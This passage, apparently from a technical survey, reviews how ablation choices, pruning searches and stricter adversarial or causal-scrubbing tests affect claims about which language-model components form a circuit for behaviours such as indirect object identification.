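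Optimal ablation also showed more clearly where GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, recalls facts. Li and Janson removed the subject of a sentence, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and measured how much of the lost probability returned when they restored a block of five attention layers at the last token. When they removed the subject with noise, the best block restored 20.2%, and blocks centered on layers 15 to 23 restored 7.0% on average. When they used an optimal constant instead, the best block restored 42.6% and those middle blocks only 1.7%, so layers that had seemed modestly relevant now seemed nearly irrelevant.

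The optimal loss may not reflect a component's true importance. Li and Janson acknowledge that some spoofing may remain, because a component that normally carries exact information may have no neutral value. They also acknowledge that fitting optimal constants to replace everything outside a circuit may activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task. They consider this unlikely for complex tasks, since dormant mechanisms would waste capacity, but backup heads give some reason to doubt that argument.

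Like mean ablation, optimal ablation also fails to detect when the network needs a component's constant output. In the four-component network, the optimal replacement for C is 2, its usual value, so C's measured importance is zero. All the damage from setting C to zero would count as spoofing.

### Retesting three published circuits

Miller and colleagues examined the same problem for whole circuits. Researchers usually test a circuit's *faithfulness*, or how closely it reproduces the full model's behavior, by ablating everything outside it. Miller and colleagues identified six choices researchers make in such an experiment.

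| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Granularity | Whole heads and MLPs, the separate inputs to each head, neurons, or features |
| Part ablated | A node (a component's whole output), an edge (that output as one later component receives it), or a complete path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, mean, resample or noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only the ones that the circuit specifies |
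| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a corrupted one |
| Set | The circuit, or everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier works, and no two had made all the same choices. They then retested three published circuits with different combinations.

Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit for indirect object identification recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference, which they measured by mean-ablating nodes at specific token positions. They described the circuit as a set of connections, but ablating nodes leaves every connection between the included heads intact, whether or not the circuit includes it. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated the edges outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit's logit difference between the correct and incorrect names was larger than the full model's. Ablating at every token position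 lowered the scores. Resampling instead of using the mean also lowered them, though the effect was not statistically significant for edges. Some combinations of these choices gave scores below zero.

The score also depended on how it was averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The two averages are equal, so the score is 100%. If we instead compute a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues had used the first method, and switching to the second raised the circuit's score substantially. Scores also varied widely between sentences. They were higher when the sentence named the subject first, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but match it poorly on many individual sentences.

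The second circuit completes Python documentation in a small four-layer model that has attention heads but no MLPs. In the original test, which resampled nodes, the circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. With edge ablation, the circuit did much better when removed edges were replaced with mean values than with resampled ones. Restricting the circuit to the token positions in its published description lowered its scores. Miller and colleagues infer that important computation happens at positions the description leaves out.

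The third circuit, in the model Pythia 2.8B, retrieves which sport a famous athlete plays. The test measures how often the model ranks the correct sport above the two alternatives, so guessing would score 33%. Mean-ablating the entire model also gave about 33%. Under resampling, both the circuit and the fully ablated model scored 0%.

Missing information alone cannot push a score below chance. Every replacement activation came from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so the ablated components were supplying a wrong answer, and the circuit's correct signal was too weak to override it. The circuit could still play a part in recalling the sport. Ablating it destroyed performance with either replacement, and its discoverers wanted to locate the recall, not find every component involved in the task.

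### Does the ablation define the task?

Retesting a trained network cannot show which score is correct, because nobody knows the true circuit. Miller and colleagues therefore used tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiler rather than training, so every step is known. One of them reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". In this network, the connection from the input to an attention head carries only the letters' positions. Positions are the same for every string of a given length, so resampling leaves them intact and the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation erases the positions, and the network fails.

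Earlier researchers defined the correct circuit by zero ablation and tested three automatic search methods that used or approximated resampling. All three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues instead defined the correct circuit by resampling and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three recovered it perfectly.

They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." For example, a researcher studying indirect object identification should use zero ablation if the explanation is meant to include how the model decides that a name should come next, and mean ablation if it takes that for granted and covers only how the model chooses between the names.

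In an online forum discussion of the paper, a reader objected that a clearly asked question has one correct ablation. For example, finding out what it takes to produce a behavior from scratch requires zero ablation. Someone replying on the paper's behalf agreed and said this had been the intended point. The two positions differ in emphasis, since "the ablation defines the task" could suggest that any method is as good as another once it is reported, whereas the reader's position makes researchers responsible for deciding on the question first. Li and Janson follow that order with optimal ablation, stating a question and deriving the method from it.

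A question that sounds clear may still allow two ablations. Mean ablation and resampling both seem to fit "Does it matter which athlete is in the prompt?", but they gave very different scores for the sports circuit. Another comment in the discussion helps explain why. If f(a) is the performance with replacement a, one might want its average over all replacements, E[f(A(X′))]. Mean ablation instead averages the activations before the model uses them, which gives f(E[A(X′)]), and a single resample gives f for one draw. All three agree on average if f is linear, but networks are not linear. The draws in the sports test were also not neutral, because they always pointed to a wrong sport. So the question has to specify whether the model should have no information about the athlete or misleading information.

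### Zero and mean ablation in newer models

In a 2026 experiment, the result depended on what replaced the removed component. An independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a recently repeated word or phrase. To find out which attention head drove it, the researcher ablated the heads in that layer one at a time on 2,000 sequences in which a token recurs. Replacing head 3's output with zero reduced the feature's activity by 57%, suggesting a simple circuit of one head and one feature. Replacing the output with its mean instead raised the activity by 7%. Under mean ablation, no head in the layer changed the feature's activity by more than about 14%.

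The researcher thinks the model reacted unpredictably because it had never encountered a head output of zero. That may be right, but the researcher computed the mean over the same sequences, all of which contain a repetition. If L12H3 sends a similar signal whenever something repeats, the mean would preserve part of that signal, and the head would look irrelevant even if the feature depended on it. A mean over text without repetitions would help distinguish the two explanations. The percentages also come from a single run. The two methods do not always give different results, since a second feature fell by about 30% under both when the researcher ablated head 6.

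Zero and mean ablation often give similar results in larger comparisons. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, then measured how much accuracy each task lost when they ablated its own or another task's circuit. For circuits of heads and MLPs, the losses under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. For circuits of individual neurons, the correlation was 0.80 or 0.86, depending on how they selected the neurons. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for the five heads in Llama 3.1 8B that matter most for a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing these heads cut performance by 40.6% and replacing them with their means cut it by 36.3%, a difference within the variation between samples.

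Pochinkov and colleagues observed that most attention neurons average close to zero, so replacing their activations with zero is nearly the same as replacing them with the average. We should expect the two methods to disagree where the average is far from zero, and massive activations are the extreme case. The L12H3 experiment measured one head's effect on one feature, and the methods may disagree about that even when they agree on how much accuracy is lost by removing a whole circuit.

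Tests that remove a set of heads can rank sets differently from tests that keep only that set, even with the same replacement. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which adapts Llama models to languages with little training data, normally uses mean ablation but repeated its tests with zeros. In the 3-billion-parameter model, removing the chosen circuit still did more damage than removing a comparison group labeled "near-zero" (16.04 against 5.59). But keeping only the comparison group preserved the behavior better than keeping only the circuit (69.90 against 63.95). The paper suggests this can happen because of redundancy, or because zeroing the other heads removes interference.

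Resampling is the method most likely to give different results from the others. Pochinkov and colleagues ablated a random half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, which normally predicts the next token correctly 60% of the time. Accuracy fell to 51% with peak values, 50% with means and 48% with zeros. With activations resampled from random characters, random tokens or generated text, it fell to between 18% and 27%. These inputs were unrelated to the text being predicted, so their activations were far less suitable replacements than those from matched prompts would have been.

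When replacement methods disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which result to discard. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits that copy rare or common words in five Pythia models. They tested whether connections found only with words of a certain frequency help most with words of that frequency. Under resampling, these connections had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points on words of that frequency, which was statistically significant in every model. The advantage was not significant under mean ablation and nearly disappeared under zero ablation, so they concluded that resampling had probably created it.

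The reported figures support this less firmly than the significance tests suggest. In the three largest models, the advantage was larger under mean ablation (4.8 to 6.9 points) than under resampling, but it varied too much to be statistically significant. Under zero ablation, adding the connections raised accuracy in those models by less than half a point for words of any frequency, so any advantage could only have been very small.

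## If a small circuit reproduces the behavior, was the rest irrelevant?

Suppose a researcher ablates everything outside a small circuit, using chosen replacement values, and the behavior survives. This shows that the circuit can produce the behavior when the rest of the network is held at those values. In the intact network, though, the rest might strengthen the circuit's effect, duplicate it or counteract it.

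### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues noticed part of this problem when they found the backup heads, and proposed three criteria for a circuit instead of one. M is the full model and H is the circuit. F(H) is the average logit difference when everything outside H is ablated, and H \ K is the circuit with a set of components K removed.

- Faithfulness: |F(M) − F(H)| is small.
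- Completeness: |F(H \ K) − F(M \ K)| is small for every set K inside H.
- Minimality: for every component v in H, there is some set K in the rest of H for which |F(H \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(H \ K)| is large.

Faithfulness compares the full model's performance with its performance when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Completeness repeats this comparison with every possible subset of the circuit's components also ablated, so it can reveal a component outside the circuit that takes over when one inside it is ablated. Minimality tests only whether each component in the circuit is useful, so it provides no evidence about the components left out.

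The four-component network from earlier illustrates what the criteria detect. A supplies the answer, B supplies it if A is missing, C is a constant multiplier, and D is unconnected.

| Circuit | Ablation | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | Zero | Yes | No | Yes |
| A, B, C | Zero | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A, B, C, D | Zero | Yes | Yes | No |
| A, B | Mean | Yes | Yes | Yes |

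The circuit of A and C is faithful but incomplete. If A is removed, the full network still scores 6 because B takes over, but the circuit scores 0. The last row is more troubling because mean ablation doesn't change C, so a circuit without C passes all three tests. These tests can't show that a component matters if the chosen ablation leaves it unchanged.

Completeness is also hard to test. The 26-head circuit for indirect object identification has about 67 million possible sets K. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built up one node at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The first two methods found only small mismatches. The third found mismatches of up to 3.09, so with some parts of the circuit removed, the heads outside it changed the logit difference by as much as 87% of the model's normal value. The sets with these large mismatches mixed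 heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret most of them.

They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads. It was about as faithful as the full circuit, so anyone judging only by faithfulness and size would have preferred it. But when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads from both the simpler circuit and the full model, the model did much better, which showed that the circuit had left out relevant heads.

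*Circuit Condensation* (2026) produces circuits small enough that every subset can be tested. It repeatedly cuts the least important connections and trains an adapter, a small add-on to the model, to reproduce the original outputs through the connections that remain. But the adapter changes the computation, so exhaustively testing the condensed circuit can't establish which parts of the original model were irrelevant.

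A circuit can outperform the model it came from. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) applies Wang and colleagues' criteria to a model that learns labels from examples in its prompt. A circuit of 189 heads outperformed the intact model on both kinds of label tested, with either mean or resample ablation at the final position. If that is right, the discarded heads together reduced performance, and an explanation of how well the intact model performs would have to include them.

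### How pruning finds a circuit

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Many later methods instead search for one automatically, using adjustable switches like Nam and colleagues' gates and rewarding the search for turning them off. The set of switches is called a mask, and the search minimizes a quantity such as

task loss + λ · (number of parts kept)

where λ sets how much extra loss is acceptable in exchange for a smaller circuit.

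Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, put the switches on connections. If y is the signal that a connection normally carries and ỹ is the signal from a slightly altered prompt, the receiving component gets

z · y + (1 − z) · ỹ

The search adjusts z between 0 and 1 to minimize the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, then rounds z to 0 or 1. In CodeLlama-13B, it found a circuit for evaluating logical expressions that used 1,041 of 3.9 million connections. The circuit was right 79.25% of the time, compared with 82% for the full model, and gave the same answer as the full model on 90% of prompts.

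Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that even a circuit that matches the full model's outputs perfectly can misrepresent the model's computation. This can happen because the objective rewards correct outputs from few parts and has no term for whether those parts do what they did before pruning.

### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

The clearest case for small circuits comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The OpenAI group trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

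They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Their circuits consist of very small *nodes*: single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single entries that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. For each task, they searched for a circuit as follows:

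1. Freeze the model's weights and give each node a number between −1 and 1. A node with a positive number stays active. Any other node is fixed at its mean over the training data, at every token of every prompt.
2. Run the masked model on a batch of task examples, and add a penalty for each active node to the task loss.
3. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent. An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so the calculation substitutes the slope of a smooth curve.
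4. Change the number of active nodes until the circuit just reaches a target loss, normally 0.15. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the correct token. Then fit a scale and a shift to the final logits, because pruned models are often badly calibrated.
5. Repeat the search with different settings, for a total of 256 runs per model and task.

At any given loss, circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code about equally well. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string.

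Gao and colleagues found that ablating everything outside a circuit preserved performance on the task, so the circuit was sufficient. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so they also call it necessary. The second result is evidence against a discarded backup that could produce the behavior alone, as B can in the four-component network. But it doesn't rule out discarded nodes that contribute to the behavior and can't produce it without the circuit.

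Testing predictions about the unpruned model provides better evidence. The circuit for closing nested lists measures depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding tokens. If the full model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model treat a nested list as a flat one. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment also made the model treat a flat list as nested, as expected from the circuit.

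To simplify that circuit, they removed an attention layer that amplifies the depth signal and scaled up the signal from an earlier layer to compensate. They justified this with a separate test on ordinary code. Setting the removed layer's contribution to zero raised the loss by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a multiple of the earlier signal raised the loss by only 0.0007. The contribution was therefore relevant, but it could mostly be predicted from the earlier signal, which the circuit already included. This is a better reason to leave the layer out than a small ablation effect would be, because it identifies what the layer was doing.

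Gao and colleagues do not claim that their circuits are fully faithful. Their test fixes each discarded node at its mean. A stricter test would allow any discarded node to take any value it has during training, which they found much harder to satisfy in early experiments. They argue that the weaker test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is, because pushing a network into unnatural states should usually hurt its performance. This is reasonable for a circuit chosen in advance, but pruning searches an enormous number of masks for the ones that perform well, so it can find the rare unnatural states that help.

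### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

A researcher who replicated the work in February 2026 found evidence of this. The researcher trained the new models on simple stories instead of code, and the main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones, mostly held. Zero ablation usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, so the researcher used it for the rest of the experiments.

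One task was to continue a sentence like "when Rita went out," with "he" or "she", depending on the name. About 10 nodes were enough to do this well. The researcher then replaced the correct answers with nonsense: "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with over 95% accuracy. The real task needed fewer nodes, which is somewhat reassuring, but the model had no reason to have learned the nonsense task. The search itself can therefore produce a small circuit with a low loss.

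The circuits for real tasks also differed from the original model. In the model, one head attends strongly from the last token back to the name. A pruned pronoun circuit contained this head but none of the nodes that determine where it attends, so it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names, so averaging over the sentence passed on little except the name. A reader could not tell from the circuit that the original model directs this head's attention to the name.

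Pruning changed what other nodes responded to. In a pruned circuit that decides between "him" and "her", one node's activation at the last token depended on the gender of the first name, but in the original model it did not depend on the first name at all. A node in another circuit separated questions from statements only after pruning. A description of such nodes based on their activity in the pruned network would describe something that pruning created. Comparing their activations in both networks is an easy way to check for this.

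The most serious failure appeared on new prompts. In a simplified version of indirect object identification, the model reads a sentence such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" and should continue with "him", which matches the gender of the first name. The researcher pruned the model using only sentences with one male and one female name. On these sentences, a circuit can also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the gender of the second name. The two rules give different answers only when both names have the same gender.

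The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 89% on sentences with different genders and 81% on sentences with the same gender, counting only "him" and "her", so it can't have been relying mainly on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched. These circuits had passed the sufficiency test on the original sentences by following a rule that the full model mostly didn't use.

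### How normalization can inflate a small signal

The normalization step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, may partly explain why a small circuit can reproduce the behavior. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 nodes each add 1 unit toward the correct answer and the divisor is 10. The signal reaching the output is 20/10 = 2. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes and the divisor stays at 10, the signal falls to 2/10 = 0.2. But pruning also removes much of the rest of the stream, which can shrink the divisor. If the divisor falls to 1, the signal is 2/1 = 2 again, and the 18 discarded nodes seem to have made no difference.

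In the replication, pruning did shrink the final residual stream. To prevent the resulting amplification, the researcher ran the original model on each batch and used its divisors in the pruned model. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach the same loss, so some of the nodes that ordinary pruning discards must have been contributing to the answer in the original model. The scale that Gao and colleagues fit to the final logits could also enlarge a weak signal, and they say they are unsure whether the adjustment is justified.

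Freezing the divisors did not reliably produce better circuits. It improved performance on same-gender sentences in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one. The researcher cautions that this difference could be due to chance in the choice of pruning settings, since each model's 100 runs all used the same settings.

The researcher who ran the replication considers the pruning method flawed but draws no conclusion about whether training with sparse weights is promising. The replication may also overstate the problem for Gao and colleagues, because most of the failures came from circuits found with zero ablation, whereas they used mean ablation. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though the circuits it found needed around 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

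The researcher also ablated nodes one at a time in the full model and found that most of the 20 or so most important ones were missing from the circuits. But many of these nodes were active on nearly every input and had no clear meaning, and the researcher suspects they only keep later activations in their normal range, much as a constant would. If so, an explanation of how the model chooses a pronoun could reasonably leave them out, but it would still be wrong to call them irrelevant. In the online discussion, a reader reported similar failures with another method and recommended ablating random or adversarially chosen subsets of the discarded parts instead of all of them at once.

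### Several circuits can pass the same tests

A circuit that is faithful to the model may not be the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. Two nodes, A and B, each copy an input that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. With everything else set to zero, A alone reproduces the output perfectly, and so does B alone. Choosing the smallest circuit eliminates the pair but leaves a tie between A and B. Setting A to zero leaves the full network's output unchanged, which rules out the circuit of A alone, and setting B to zero likewise rules out the circuit of B alone. Only the circuit containing both nodes matches the network under both interventions.

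Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They ran every possible circuit in it as a separate network, and 85 were perfectly accurate. For each of those 85, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

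They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and swapping activations between inputs to find neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps. They tried two algorithms, and both fit perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. So the problem also affects methods that start from an algorithm.

The median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. These totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, because two circuits that differ by one harmless connection count separately. Still, every network in the study had more than one circuit reading.

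Language models show the same ambiguity. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification, adding a penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit. They found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that had only 96 in common. Each circuit chose the right name every time when every connection outside it was set to zero. In 20 searches without the penalty, the circuits averaged 99.95% accuracy, but only 20 connections appeared in every circuit.

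Both circuits also passed a necessity check like Gao and colleagues'. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit and left the rest of the model running, accuracy fell to 46%. But the rest of the model still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. Perhaps the 96 connections shared by both circuits were essential, or perhaps other active connections interfered. Either way, the low accuracy did not mean that the rest of the model was irrelevant to the task.

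Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms are present and active during normal operation. Their tests don't establish this, because a circuit that works alone may work differently inside the full model. For example, their smallest circuit chooses the right name 86.7% of the time when run alone. It has three connections, running from the input through the first MLP and head 7 of layer 10 to the output.

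Wang and colleagues had identified that head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of the name it attends to. In the full model, it mostly attends to "Mary", the correct answer, and so makes that answer less likely. In the three-connection circuit, it receives nothing that would favor one position over another, so it should attend to all of them equally. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head probably lowers the logit of "John" more, leaving "Mary" with the higher logit. If so, the circuit gets the right answer from a head that makes that answer less likely in the full model.

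The choice of objective also affects how much circuits vary. Chen and colleagues repeated Bhaskar and colleagues' method with different random starts. When they required only the right name, the least similar circuits shared 6.4% of their combined connections. When they required the circuit to match the model's full set of predictions, the figure rose to 34%. Requiring a circuit to match more of the model's behavior rules out some alternatives, though many remain.

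*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) examined the question in three newer models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions. In one, the intermediate step is "Simba" and the answer is "Scar", both characters in *The Lion King*. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the intermediate step. This made the models rank the intermediate answer above the final one in 28 of 32 cases, whereas replacing 12 random neurons never did.

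Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. This happened more often when the model's confidence in its original answer was lower, although Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results. These experiments identify neurons that can change an answer, which may not be the ones that normally produce it. Still, they show that a successful intervention on one group is weak evidence that the neurons outside it don't matter.

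Circuits that look different may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared 75 circuits for copying words and found that the connections shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. They suggest that when several connections are redundant, small differences in the data determine which ones the search keeps. Their methods can detect real differences, since they found separate mechanisms in small transformers trained to use two different rules. By contrast, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) finds that different but defensible analysis choices produce circuits that are not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore have to test whether two circuits are equivalent, because comparing their diagrams isn't enough.

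Méloux and colleagues consider several replies to their results, including that explanations need not be unique as long as they help people predict and control the model. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the world differently but make the same predictions. This reply works for circuits that agree on everything a user cares about, but not for the pronoun circuits that failed on same-gender sentences, because those circuits made the wrong predictions.

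Another reply is to prefer the simplest circuit. Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one candidate. Simplicity is also a poor guide to relevance, because the simplest faithful circuit will usually omit backups and duplicated signals. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to give a causal justification for every part it excludes. They concede that even these requirements may not yield a unique explanation, and that results from toy networks may not carry over to large language models. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

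## Which stricter tests can catch a wrongly discarded component?

Ablating everything outside a circuit at once tests only one combination of removals. Suppose a circuit contributes 3 to the output, and the discarded components include P, which adds 5, and Q, which subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the output at 3, so the circuit looks complete. But removing only P lowers the output to −2, and removing only Q raises it to 8. This is *cancellation*, the reverse of the redundancy in the four-component network, where either A or B could be removed but not both.

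Removing P and Q one at a time would show that each has an effect. A pruning search doesn't do this, so it can discard a set of components whose effects happen to cancel. If that set contains hundreds of components with small individual effects, single removals may not reveal them.

### Removing random and worst-case subsets

A stricter test keeps the circuit and removes only some of the rest. If we remove P and Q each with probability one half, the output is off by 5 half the time. We can also remove components partially, by multiplying each one by a mask m between 0 and 1:

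output = 3 + 5 · m(P) − 5 · m(Q)

The output stays at 3 only when the two masks are equal. If P and Q were irrelevant, it would stay at 3 for any masks.

Testing random subsets can miss rare failures. If the damage appears only when ten particular components are removed and ten others are present, a random subset will reveal it about once in a million tries. An adversarial test instead uses an optimization procedure to adjust the masks so that the output is as wrong as possible.

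*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) explains why a test with an unrestricted adversary is too strict. Networks can hold more circuits than they have neurons, and the idle ones add a little noise. Suppose that on some input 500 idle components each add 0.01 and another 500 subtract 0.01. Removing a random half of them typically shifts the output by about 0.16. But an adversary can remove only the 500 negative ones and shift the output by 5, as much as removing Q does, even though the network isn't using any of them.

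The signs of the noise change from one input to the next, so a mask tuned to one input would shift the output on another by only about 0.2, while removing Q shifts it by 5 every time. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore evaluate their results with an adversary that must use the same mask settings for a whole batch of inputs. This constraint directs the adversary toward systematic errors, which are also the most likely to matter to someone who edits the model.

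### Building the test into the decomposition

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, made this test part of their definition of irrelevance. Their method, a form of *parameter decomposition*, divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. It approximates each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents:

W ≈ Σ꜀ U꜀ V꜀ᵀ

Each subcomponent reads one direction, V꜀, from its input and writes one direction, U꜀, to its output. A separate remainder term holds whatever the sum of the subcomponents leaves out.

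A second network looks at the model's activations and assigns each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1 at each token. The importance limits how far the subcomponent can be ablated:

m = g + (1 − g) · r, where r can be any number from 0 to 1

The mask m must be 1 when g is 1, but can take any value when g is 0. The aim is to keep the model's output nearly the same for every choice of r across all the subcomponents. So a subcomponent is unimportant on an input if we can ablate it to any degree, in any combination with the other unimportant ones, without changing the output. Under this definition, P and Q are both important.

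Bushnaq and colleagues show how a weaker definition could fail. For each input in a dataset, one could invent a component that reproduces the model's output on that input and call it unimportant on all others. Keeping only the important component would then give the right output for each input, but the components would form a lookup table that explains nothing about the model. The stricter definition rules this out because adding the "unimportant" components back would disrupt the output.

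Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

loss = β₁ · L(adversarial) + β₂ · L(random) + β₃ · L(importance) + β₄ · L(frequency) + β₅ · L(remainder)

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Adversarial | KL divergence between the original and masked outputs, with r chosen to make it large |
| Random | The same divergence, with r drawn at random |
| Importance | Sum of gᵖ over subcomponents, which is low when few are important |
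| Frequency | Sum of gᵖ · log₂(1 + the subcomponent's total gᵖ over the batch), which discourages merging unrelated functions |
| Remainder | Average squared size of the weights that the subcomponents miss |

An earlier version of the method used only random masks. Bushnaq and colleagues found that without the adversarial term, an adversary could make the output worse than random by removing supposedly unimportant parts.

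They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed, about 10,000 ended up in use, and an average of 205 were important at each token. The next table gives the model's prediction loss with different subcomponents active, and the share of its training compute that the original model needed to reach the same loss.

| Active subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
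|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random portions of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The loss was lower when random portions of the subcomponents judged unimportant were kept than when all of them were removed. Collectively, they still seem to help, although the difference could also arise because training rewarded good performance under random masks but not under complete removal.

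The decomposition was much less robust to an adversary. When the adversary optimized the masks, the KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, setting every weight matrix to zero gives about 67. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore essential. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect they could make the decomposition substantially more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations someone would realistically perform on the model and for which inputs.

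### Six subcomponents or 150?

The same work shows how much the choice of test can change an explanation. Given "The princess lost", the model assigns a probability of 58.6% to "her". Bushnaq and colleagues first searched for the subcomponents behind this prediction without random or adversarial masks, and found six. Four carry information about gender forward from "princess", and two respond to "lost" and favor a pronoun.

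| Other subcomponents | Probability of "her" with the 6 kept | Probability of "her" with the 150 kept |
|---|---|---|
| All removed | 89.5% | 100.0% |
| Randomly masked | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| Adversarially masked | Under 0.05% | 44.3% |

The set of 150 came from a second search that included random and adversarial masks. The six passed the random test easily and failed only the adversarial one. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the six can promote "her" but can't suppress the pathways that would predict something else. Part of the collapse may come from masks that exploit noise, since they had to work on only one prompt.

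A second example is harder to attribute to noise. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 54.7%. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed one attention layer's output subcomponents at the last token from the full model, this fell to 1.5%. But when they switched off everything outside their pruned graph and then removed the layer's output subcomponents inside it, the probability stayed near 100%. The layer would have looked safe to discard under the usual circuit test, even though the full model depends on it for this prediction.

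If P and Q cancel on every input, a researcher could instead treat them as one component that contributes 0 and leave it out. Bushnaq and colleagues group related subcomponents only after training, and they acknowledge that testing them separately may be stricter than necessary.

### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far ask only whether the discarded parts matter. *Causal scrubbing*, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, also tests what an explanation claims about the parts it keeps. The researcher writes the explanation as a small diagram of steps and matches each step to a part of the network. The method then makes every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is right:

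- A part that the explanation calls irrelevant gets its activation from any other input.
- A part with a stated meaning gets its activation from another input on which that meaning has the same value. If the part supposedly reports whether a number is greater than 3, an input of 5 can be swapped for an 8.

If these replacements make the loss worse, the explanation has missed something. They expose cancellation only when the components vary across inputs and are resampled from different inputs. Suppose P is 5s and Q is −5s, where s is +1 for half the inputs and −1 for the rest. P and Q fail to cancel half the time if their values come from two different random inputs, but they always cancel if both values come from the same input. If P is always 5 and Q is always −5, resampling changes neither.

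*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small programs whose workings are known. One program adds four digits in a certain order, and 24 explanations give different orders. The correct explanation had a loss of 0, and explanations that were more wrong had higher losses, as they should if the method works.

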